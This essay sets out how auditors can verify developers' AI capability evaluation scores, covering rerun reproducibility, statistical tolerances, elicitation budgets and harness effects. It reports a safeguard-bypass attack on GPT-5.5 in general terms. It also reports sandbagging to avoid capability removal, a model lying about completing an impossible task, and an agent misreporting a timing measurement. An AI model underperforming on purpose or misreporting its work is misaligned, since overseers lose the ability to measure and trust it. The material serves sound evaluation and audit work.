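Something as minor as a command printing the current time gives the model different text in the second run, so its next step may differ even if its arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Developers can reduce such differences by packaging exact versions of all the software, cutting off the internet, fixing the clock, and limiting the number of steps in a run rather than the hours. They can also record replies from outside services and play them back, but this works only as long as the model keeps sending the same requests.

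A scorer that is itself a language model has the same sampling and rounding problems. It may pass a borderline transcript on one day and fail it on the next, so even rescoring may not give identical grades. (The developer may also have retired the scorer model since.)

### How engineers make outputs repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels solve the batch problem directly by adding each request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test with these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

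Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they don't use the best method for each batch size. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short outputs with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with its improved batch-invariant ones. SGLang has since adopted the approach. Gond and colleagues found that its deterministic mode produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on batches of stored requests, so the same evaluation would take roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as long. On a shared server, the slowdown also affects other users. When 11 requests were running and only one needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

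Gond and colleagues built LLM-42 to avoid this. It lets the model write at full speed and then checks the result:

1. The model generates a few dozen tokens with the ordinary fast kernels.
2. The system runs those tokens through the same model again, in a checking pass of fixed size. Because the size never changes, neither does the order of addition.
3. The system keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next one from the checking pass, throws away the rest and carries on from there.

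Checking tokens is much faster than generating them, because the model can process existing tokens in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. When every request needed a repeatable answer, it was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

Gond and colleagues list evaluation runs and safety audits among the uses for repeatable outputs. But they measured speed only on a model with 8 billion parameters, and their prototype cannot reuse stored work from earlier turns of a conversation. An agent that takes 200 steps would have to reprocess its entire growing transcript at each step, which could take more time than the method saves.

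### When an identical rerun is possible, and what it proves

To reproduce a transcript, the auditor needs the same weights, the same kernels and library versions, and the same type and normally the same number of GPUs. The batches must also match, or the kernels must be batch-invariant. The temperature must be zero, or the auditor must have the seeds and a sampler that reproduces its choices. In an agent task, every tool must also return identical text. Ordinary commercial APIs rarely offer all of this. Joshi and colleagues note that providers may replace a model behind an unchanged name, and that OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" outputs for a fixed seed.

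The developer must also have prepared for an exact rerun. If the original run used ordinary kernels, switching on a deterministic mode afterwards will make the auditor's reruns match one another, but not necessarily the original transcripts. An auditor who wants an exact rerun therefore has to ask for one before the evaluation starts, just as they have to ask in advance for logs to be kept.

Where all the conditions hold, a match is strong evidence that the log came from this model with these settings, or with settings that differed only in ways that didn't affect the output, such as a higher token limit that no attempt reached. Nobody could guess 500 long transcripts token by token, as they might guess a score.

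Reproducing a score with a fixed seed does not show that the score is typical. A developer could run the 500 attempts with each of 20 seeds, get scores between 33% and 46%, and submit only the run that scored 33%. The auditor would reproduce that run exactly. Joshi and colleagues also argue that a single deterministic run tends to understate both what a model can do and how often it does something dangerous, because rare outputs appear only in repeated samples. Either error could make a model appear to be below a threshold that it actually exceeds.

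They give this as a reason not to make identical outputs the main goal, and prefer that repeated runs produce each outcome about equally often. An auditor can have both, because a sampler with recorded seeds can give varied attempts that are each repeatable. The auditor could reproduce a few of the original attempts exactly to check where the log came from, and run enough new seeds to find out whether 38% is usual.

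If the transcripts don't match, the first difference may help to explain why. At temperature zero, rounding would produce a difference where two tokens were almost equally likely. If the model the auditor is testing gives the recorded token a probability of 1% and another token 98%, rounding is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor should ask whether the checkpoint, the prompt or the settings were different. The auditor might not need to generate new text to check this. The model could process the stored transcript, including the tool replies, as in LLM-42's checking pass, and the auditor could see whether each recorded token was likely. This would avoid the problem of a changing environment, but it would still require access to the weights or to an API that reveals the probabilities.

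## How close a rerun has to come

The auditor's score will rarely equal the recorded 38% unless the developer prepared for an exact replay. The auditor therefore has to choose a tolerance before seeing the new score. An auditor who chooses afterwards can talk themselves into accepting almost any difference, or repeat the evaluation until a score comes close enough.

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) set rules against this for a project in which people reran experiments from machine-learning papers. The people doing the reruns had to settle any unspecified seeds and number of repetitions before looking at scores. They could not discard a valid run just because it disagreed with the paper, and they recorded trial runs and corrected runs separately, with reasons. An auditor could adopt all of these rules.

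The tolerance should depend on how large a difference would matter. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends starting from the smallest effect of interest. For an auditor, that effect depends largely on how far the recorded score is from the threshold. A recorded score of 38% is 12 points below the threshold of 50%, so a rerun within a 5-point tolerance would still be below the threshold. If the developer had recorded 47%, the same tolerance would allow a rerun score of 52%, which would reverse the conclusion.

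A tolerance based on the spread between runs gets wider as the evaluation gets noisier. Wang and colleagues based theirs mainly on the spread of five reruns. In one timing experiment, it was wide enough to accept both the 32.5 seconds an AI agent measured and the 206 seconds it reported instead, and the substitution showed up only in the execution records.

### Variation between attempts and between tasks

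A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, for the reasons in the previous section. Its score also depends on which tasks the developer included, since another 100 hacking tasks might be easier or harder. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score into these two parts. More attempts at each task reduce the variance between attempts, but only more tasks reduce the variance from the choice of tasks.

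The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the average it would reach over many repetitions. For n independent attempts with success rate p, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of that average. For 190 successes in 500 attempts, the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points. However, the developer made five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. Suppose the table of verdicts looks like this:

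| Successes in five attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 39 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 15 |

The model got the same result in all five attempts on 54 of the 100 tasks. If the auditor reruns the same tasks, their difficulty does not change, so only the variation between attempts counts and the standard error is 1.5 points. If the auditor wants to predict the model's score on other tasks of the same kind, the standard error is 3.9 points. The simple formula gives 2.2 points, which is too large for a rerun of the same tasks and too small for a prediction about other tasks.

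Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same distinction and notes that people usually care about the underlying ability rather than the particular questions. An auditor needs the smaller figure to help judge whether the rerun matches the record, and the larger one to help judge whether the score supports a conclusion about hacking ability.

The difference between two runs of 500 attempts has a standard error of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points, so chance alone would rarely separate the two scores by more than about 4 points. A rerun at 47% would need another explanation.

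Measurements on real agents are consistent with this. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For one combination, which averaged 34.4%, the simple formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but the measured value was only 1.5.

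Setting the temperature to zero changed some scores without reducing the spread. One model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with the same harness. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it can shift the expected score. An auditor who lowered it would also no longer be repeating the developer's procedure.

### Related tasks and paired comparisons

Many evaluations contain families of related tasks. Ten hacking tasks might all use the same imaginary company network, so a model that understands the network does well on all ten. These tasks carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the squared standard error:

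SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same family. If tasks in a family tend to succeed or fail together, the sum is positive and the standard error rises. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

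The correction matters most for claims about other tasks. When the auditor reruns the same tasks, the families are the same in both runs and only the attempts are new. (A server fault that spoiled a whole family at once would still link them.)

Comparing results task by task can make a rerun much more informative. Miller shows that when two models tend to do well and badly on the same questions, taking the difference on each question removes part of the variation between questions. A faithful rerun tests the same model, with the same chance of success on each task both times, so all of that variation cancels.

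Wang shows how much pairing and repetition can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With only the total scores from one run of each model, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many attempts at each problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

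A paired test requires the developer to keep every verdict with a task identifier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a comparison in which the researchers had stored the individual outcomes but not linked them across conditions. They could compare only three averages per condition, although a paired test would have needed no further model calls.

### Scores on opposite sides of the threshold

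Suppose a second developer's evaluation has 50 long tasks, with one attempt at each and a threshold of 75%. The model succeeds on 34 tasks (68%), so the developer concludes that it is below the threshold. The auditor reruns the evaluation, and the model succeeds on 40 (80%).

If the auditor treats the runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.68 × 0.32/50 + 0.80 × 0.20/50) ≈ 0.087

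The scores differ by 12 points with a standard error of about 8.7, so the difference is 1.4 standard errors. This is less than the conventional 1.96, so the auditor could truthfully report no statistically significant difference. But one score is below the threshold and the other is above it, so the two runs support opposite decisions about safeguards.

Failing to find a difference does not establish agreement. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the sample was too small or too variable to detect one. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) criticise replication projects that counted two non-significant results as a success, because small enough samples can almost always produce that outcome. In an audit with ten tasks, a recorded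 score of 60% and a rerun score of 90% would not differ significantly by the same calculation, so a developer could make its results easier to "confirm" by offering fewer tasks.

Comparing the two runs task by task might show whether the difference between them is more than chance. Suppose the auditor's run solved all 34 tasks that the developer's run solved, plus six more. If only chance were at work, each of the six changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all six going the same way would be 1 in 32, which is significant at the usual 5% level. If the rerun had instead gained ten tasks and lost four, the totals would be the same but the difference would not be significant.

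The developer's conclusion was also weak before any rerun, and the auditor could have seen this by recalculating from the record. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for small sets of tasks. For the developer's 34 successes out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 54% to 79%, which includes the threshold. The auditor's 40 successes give an interval from 67% to 89%, which also includes it.

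The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, tends to be too narrow when there are few tasks. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst when a model fails every task, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the score were certain. The Wilson interval is more sensible for a dangerous-capability test with 0 successes out of 10, because it extends to 28%.

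### Testing for agreement

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor assumes that the two success rates differ by at least the tolerance, and accepts that they agree only if the data rule this out in both directions. If d is the observed difference and Δ is the tolerance, agreement at the 5% level requires both:

- (d + Δ)/SE > 1.645
- (d − Δ)/SE < −1.645

This is the same as requiring the 90% interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, to lie between −Δ and +Δ. In the example, that interval runs from −2 to +26 points, so the auditor cannot confirm agreement within 5 points, although the data don't show a difference either. Even if the auditor had got exactly 34 successes again, the interval would have extended about 15 points either side of zero, and the test would still have failed.

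With enough attempts, an auditor may find a real difference that is too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the two languages, but all four passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of 10 points.

Equivalence tests come from drug research, where they can show whether a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience paper that borrows the method, gives an approximation that relates the tolerance to the sample size. For success rates, it becomes:

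n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)²/Δ²

Here n is the number of independent attempts on each side. For a 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of confirming agreement when the true rates are equal, z₂ is 1.282. With a success rate near 80% and a tolerance of 5 points, n is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 8.56/0.0025, or about 1,100. A tolerance of 10 points needs about 270 attempts on each side, and a tolerance of 3 points needs about 3,000. If the true rates differ by 2 points, the 5-point tolerance needs about 2,200.

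The auditor can reduce the uncertainty only in the rerun's score, because the original run is already over. In the example with 50 tasks, the developer's score alone has a standard error of 6.6 points. Even if the auditor reran the evaluation thousands of times and the average was exactly 68%, the 90% interval for the difference between the scores would still extend 11 points each way. No number of independent reruns could therefore confirm agreement within 5 points. An auditor should do this calculation before paying for a rerun.

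The first developer's evaluation is easier to confirm because it includes five attempts at each task, and most tasks gave the same result every time. A paired comparison with a 5-point tolerance would need about 760 attempts on each side, less than half what the formula for independent attempts gives at a 38% success rate. The developer made only 500, but the auditor could make up for this with 16 attempts at each of the 100 tasks.

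### Few, long tasks

Running hundreds of attempts may be infeasible when each one takes a day. Results on a single long task can also vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

The most useful change may be to test whether the model's success rate is below the threshold, instead of whether the two runs agree. This takes few attempts if the rate is far below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the true rate is 40%. The auditor makes 14 independent attempts and accepts the below-threshold claim if at most seven succeed. The auditor would accept the claim about 85% of the time, but would do so less than 4% of the time if the true rate were 75%. If the true rate were 68%, the auditor would need about 250 attempts for similar reliability. The result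 applies only to the developer's setup.

If the auditor does want to compare the runs, it makes sense to spend most attempts on the tasks where the recorded results varied, which are 46 of the 100 in the table above. The auditor should still attempt each of the other tasks at least once, because a faulty scorer can also produce five identical failures.

The auditor can also get more information from each attempt by measuring partial progress. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment that ran one coding task 52 times for each combination tested and measured the delivered work on a continuous scale instead of as a pass or fail. For a hacking task, the auditor could count how many stages of the attack the model completed and score the original transcripts the same way. This count should supplement the recorded score rather than replace it, because the developer's policy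 presumably refers to complete successes.

Averages may matter less if the threshold is whether the model can do something at all. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. Similarly, one verified break-in of the kind the policy describes could outweigh a low average, but one failure would be very weak evidence that the model can't break in.

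### Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores

The research organisation Epoch AI has compared developers' reported scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The comparison covered eight developers and used the best-performing model Epoch AI had tested from each. The models included GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reported scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's to 2.8 points above.

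Llama 4 Maverick's reported score was the furthest above Epoch AI's, at 69.8% against 67%. Mistral Large's was the furthest below, at 48.6% against 51.3%, but Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's. On average, the seven were only about one point higher, which could easily be chance.

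Epoch AI found no significant difference between its scores and the developers' for any of the eight models, and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is some reassurance, but Epoch AI tested only for difference, not for equivalence. In an equivalence test with a 5-point tolerance, using Epoch AI's standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, only GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3 would pass. This ignores the uncertainty in the developers' scores, and if that were as large as Epoch AI's, none of the eight would pass. However, the standard errors probably include variation between questions, which would cancel in a paired comparison of the same questions, so the real agreement may be closer than the published figures can show.

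Reruns do not always match published results this closely. In the ReproBridge project, Wang and colleagues checked 1,463 results from 36 machine-learning papers. They obtained compatible numbers for about 70% and incompatible ones for 12.5%. For the rest, they lacked working code, necessary files, computing power or access. These results were harder to reproduce than a GPQA score, since many of the experiments involved training a model.

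Epoch AI warns that its findings may not apply to other benchmarks, and there are several reasons to doubt that they extend to unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities. Anyone with access to a model can check its GPQA score, so a developer that exaggerates the score could be embarrassed, but outsiders usually cannot check an internal hacking test. Developers may also have an incentive to understate hacking scores, because a high one can require expensive safeguards, whereas a high GPQA score is good advertising. Finally, an agent's score depends on its tools, budget and scorer, while a multiple-choice test needs little more than a prompt and an answer key.

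## How elicitation effort changes the result

Suppose the developer allowed its model two million tokens per attempt at the hacking tasks, and the auditor suspects the model needed more. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's strongest performance, and it includes setting the token limit as well as choosing the harness, the prompts and any further training. If the auditor keeps the same limit, the rerun will cut attempts short as the original run did, and the scores will probably match. If the auditor raises the limit to 20 million, the score may go up, but the auditor is no longer repeating the developer's procedure.

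What the auditor should do depends on what the developer claims on the basis of the score.

### Matching the rerun to the claim

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators separates claims about what a model can do at its best from comparisons between models and from claims about safeguards.

The developer in the example says that its model is not capable of reaching 50%, which is a claim about the model's best performance. OpenAI recommends testing such a claim with the strongest credible setup, including the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. The auditor therefore needs two runs, one with the developer's settings to check the recorded 38%, and one with stronger elicitation to check the conclusion that the model can't reach 50%. If the first run gives 39% and the second 57%, the change in elicitation is the likely cause of the difference.

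The second run is arguably reperformance too. If the developer's written procedure tells staff to find the strongest setup they can, an auditor who independently looks for one is following that procedure, even if the auditor ends up using a different harness. This argument doesn't apply if the procedure names a fixed harness and budget.

A developer might instead claim that its new model is no better at hacking than the last one. The auditor should then copy the tasks, scoring and budget and run both models, because a change that affects only one of them spoils the comparison. Press coverage in September 2026 compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the two scores came from different harnesses and that TNW's own launch coverage had omitted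 this.

Even a fair comparison holds only for the token budget tested. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and that the gap between models widens as the budget grows. Two models that look equal at a small budget may therefore not be equal at a large one.

To test a claim about safeguards, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could make within a defined budget. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted a safeguard-bypassing pattern into the conversation and kept it there across turns. With this harness, they got prohibited answers to all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 system card that the attack took six hours to develop.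 OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking that the final version worked. An auditor could usefully replay the attack against that version. If the safeguards blocked it, the auditor would still need people to look for new attacks, because OpenAI may have fixed only the one it knew about.

### How much the setup can change a score

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extreme example. With the prompts and scoring unchanged, one checkpoint scored 0.08% on a set of mathematics problems with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. With eight tokens, it almost never reached an answer. No serious evaluation would use a limit that low, but a limit of two million tokens can cut off a long hacking task in the same way.

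AISI has measured how the token budget affects performance on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. In a later analysis, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at five models on a 32-step range called The Last Ones and found that two had levelled off by 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average number of steps.

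AISI says no model it tested completed this range with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluation capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions by these models, and every rerun with the same cap would have given the same result.

McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five other benchmarks, with budgets beyond those that published evaluations typically allow:

| Benchmark | Typical budget in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
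|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the typical budgets are already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. An auditor therefore can't estimate the effect of a tight budget on one evaluation from its effect on another.

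The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, the OpenAI system card reports a success rate for GPT-5.5 of 66.7% with one attempt at each task, and 90.5% if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds.

On long tasks, the score also depends on how much of its earlier work the model can still see, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Compaction replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary so that the model can continue. GPT-5.5 performed better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction.

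OpenAI measured a similar effect after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

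ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as wide when both harnesses use the maximum setting (62.7% and 98.6%). ARC Prize published both sets of results together, using the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the other to show how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. If a safety policy set a threshold of 80%, Astra would fall below it with the Standard harness and above it with the other.

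OpenAI had an obvious reason to investigate a low score on a public benchmark, but when a model scores low on a hacking evaluation, the auditor may be the only person with an incentive to look for faults in the harness.

Sometimes the harness makes little difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default harnesses with the developers' own coding agents and found no large difference in the time horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR thought this was not very surprising, because people mostly use those agents interactively and check their work, while in METR's tasks the model works without human help.

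### Reproducing gpt-oss-20b without its harness

An auditor who can't get the developer's harness may have to build a substitute. Mavrin's *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes doing this for gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the model a score of 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified at the high reasoning setting. Mavrin says OpenAI had not disclosed the tools or the harness behind that score, and that nobody had independently reproduced it.

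Outsiders using generic harnesses had obtained much lower scores. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, while OpenAI published a score of 62.4%. In the logs of the leaderboard run, Mavrin found 860 calls to apply_patch, a file-editing tool that the harness did not provide. This suggested that the model had learned to use the tool in training.

To find other such tools, Mavrin gave the model prompts with no tool definitions and recorded which tools it tried to call. The model also named more than 170 tools when asked, but most were inventions, so Mavrin looked for the ones that appeared in real calls too. The new harness offered these tools and used the message format from the model's training. It produced these scores:

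| Test | OpenAI | Mavrin | 95% interval for Mavrin's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2% to 64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3% to 57.7% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, medium reasoning, with tools | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5% to 95.0% |

*ReCUBE* (2026), another coding benchmark, provides independent evidence that generic harnesses don't suit gpt-oss-20b. The model made about 25 formatting errors per task when run with one.

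Mavrin's results make OpenAI's scores much more believable, but they are not a reperformance, since OpenAI's harness may have worked differently. Mavrin also knew the published scores while building the replacement harness, and someone who knows them can, even unintentionally, keep improving a harness until its scores match and then stop. An auditor could avoid this by finalizing the harness on other tasks before running the tasks used for the comparison.

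An auditor who had simply used the generic harness might have accused OpenAI of exaggerating by 36 points.

### What the auditor's score proves

Let M be the best score the model could reach with credible effort, D the developer's score and A the auditor's. Leaving aside chance and false successes, neither party can score higher than the model's best:

- M ≥ D
- M ≥ A

The developer claims that M is below 50%. If the auditor elicits more strongly and gets 57%, the claim is false. If the auditor gets 38%, the result shows only that M is at least 38%, which was already clear from the developer's record. If the auditor gets 20%, the auditor's setup is probably worse than the developer's, as with the generic harness for gpt-oss.

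A higher score on a rerun can refute the claim that a capability is absent. An equal score can support that claim but not prove it. For example, if a skilled team spends a month on a different harness and still gets the original 38%, that is some evidence that there is little more capability to find.

Before reporting that 57% refutes the claim, the auditor should check that the extra successes don't come from reward hacking or contamination, which matter even more here than in a faithful rerun. The auditor should also check that the policy is about what the model can do. If it defines the threshold as 50% on this test with this harness and two million tokens, 57% with a larger budget doesn't breach it, although it suggests the policy is poor.

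Luck can also raise the score if the auditor tries many setups and reports the best result. With 20 equally good setups and 500 attempts on each, the highest score would be almost 3 points too high on average, given the standard error of 1.5 points from the previous section. The auditor can deal with this by rerunning the setup that scored highest.

### How much effort is enough

One objection is that a larger budget, a better harness or more training might always raise the score, so no auditor could confirm that a model is below a threshold. The usual reply is that elicitation effort should match what a credible user or adversary could manage.

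The reply makes the claim narrow enough to test. An auditor can investigate whether a customer with $10,000 and a month could get the model past 50%, but not everything anyone might ever do with it. Someone still has to decide who counts as credible, which depends on their access to the model. Customers may be able to change only the prompts and tools, while a thief who steals the weights can also train the model further. METR gives this as a reason to measure what a model could do after some improvement, instead of testing it as it is.

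The success rate alone may not show whether an attack is practical. If an attempt costs $50 and works one time in twenty, a success costs the attacker $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI suggests considering this expected cost as well as the success rate in reports.

Evaluators can also give a model more help than a real user could. In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and only 9.3 without it. Such feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, since an intruder can usually see whether a break-in worked, but not for hard biology questions, where the user doesn't have an answer key.

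If the score is still rising at the largest credible budget, OpenAI and AISI both say that it is only a lower bound. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more compute. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, but it may have levelled off only for one way of spending the tokens. On HealthBench, longer runs barely helped, yet repeated submissions raised the share of runs that reached a passing score by 14 points. (Part of this gain comes from counting the best submission in each run, which a real user might not be able to pick out.)

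I think the reply succeeds because it gives the auditor a claim that evidence can support. But the claim goes out of date. AISI notes that more people can afford large token budgets as tokens get cheaper, so a conclusion that was sound for an attacker with $10,000 this year may not be sound next year, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Sorting the failures

An auditor can also learn about weak elicitation from the attempts that failed. In 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with moderate further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator first gives the model good tools and basic training in using them, then sorts the remaining failures into three groups:

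- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and are easy to fix. For example, a bug cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs are easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix might do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, while one that checks less may make more mistakes.

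The evaluator works on all three using a set of development tasks, then runs a separate set of test tasks. Real failures on the test tasks count as failures. For spurious ones, the evaluator can repair the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the attempt as a success. The evaluator can treat tradeoffs as either real or spurious failures, depending on what they decided during development.

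In the hacking evaluation, 310 of the 500 attempts failed. Suppose the auditor finds that 75 of these failures were spurious, 40 because the model refused and 35 because a tool crashed. Counting all 75 as successes would raise the score from 38% to 53%, above the 50% threshold, but the model might have failed some of them anyway. If the auditor fixes the problems and repeats only those 75 attempts, the model would need to succeed in 60 of them to reach the threshold.

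The guidelines suit an audit because an outsider can check the sorting from the transcripts. METR asks for an explanation of every failed run. If the score falls significantly after the evaluator removes or repeats runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so, which is close to the auditor's second run.

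METR had not carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not tested whether the three groups are distinct. Two auditors could well disagree about whether a model that gives up early has a bad habit or lacks the ability to continue.

METR's later evaluations draw on more types of evidence. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its judgment on the model's test results and reasoning traces, and on OpenAI's statements about matters such as elicitation and training. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the best from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex. An auditor should take this help because the developer knows its model best, but the developer's statements about its own elicitation are only evidence from inquiry.

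### Deliberate underperformance

Better tools and larger budgets may not help if the model is sandbagging.

Apollo Research looks for sandbagging by testing a model with and without a reason to underperform. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed. According to the OpenAI system card, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in two of Apollo's tests and scored 99.6% in a third that gave it an incentive to stay below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model in which Apollo found no sandbagging on any task in this group.

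This is only limited reassurance, because GPT-5.5 often seemed to suspect that it was being tested. In some samples, it explicitly called the third test a sandbagging or deception test.

The auditor could build a similar comparison into the hacking evaluation by running some tasks both with and without a note saying that high scores will lead to restrictions. A large drop in scores with the note would be a strong warning. Finding no drop would be less informative, because the model might have guessed in both cases that its score had consequences.

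Further training may also bring out hidden ability, and the auditor can test whether a particular method works. METR suggests trying the evaluation procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the auditor's elicitation can't recover the ability without the password, it probably can't rule out sandbagging in the developer's model either. Recovering it would be encouraging, though a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to unlock.

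Asking the model whether it tried its best can't replace any of this, because the model may lie. In 29% of samples from another of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task.

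## Whether the tested model is still available to the auditor

By the time an auditor arrives, the developer may have further trained, replaced or deleted the model that scored 38%. If the model still exists, the auditor needs permission to use a version that doesn't refuse the tasks.

### What "the same model" means

Suppose the developer ran the hacking evaluation on a checkpoint from 3 March, trained the model for two more weeks and released it on 2 April. In May, the developer added a web search tool. It may use one name for all three versions. The auditor needs the March checkpoint to check the recorded 38%, but needs the April version to check whether the developer should have released the model without further safeguards.

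The May version has the same weights as the April one but may be able to do more. UK AISI suggests retesting after significant changes to a released system, such as adding web search, lengthening the context window or fine-tuning for a particular field.

The released model may not descend from the tested checkpoint. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how a developer may discover that a model is exploiting a faulty scorer, fix the scorer, and restart training from a point before the problem. If the tested checkpoint came from the abandoned branch, it would share only its early training with the released model.

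| Version | How it differs from the public product | What its score is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | It has had less training, or comes from an abandoned branch | What the model could do at that point |
| Helpful-only version | The developer left out the training that teaches the model to refuse | What someone who gets past the refusals could do |
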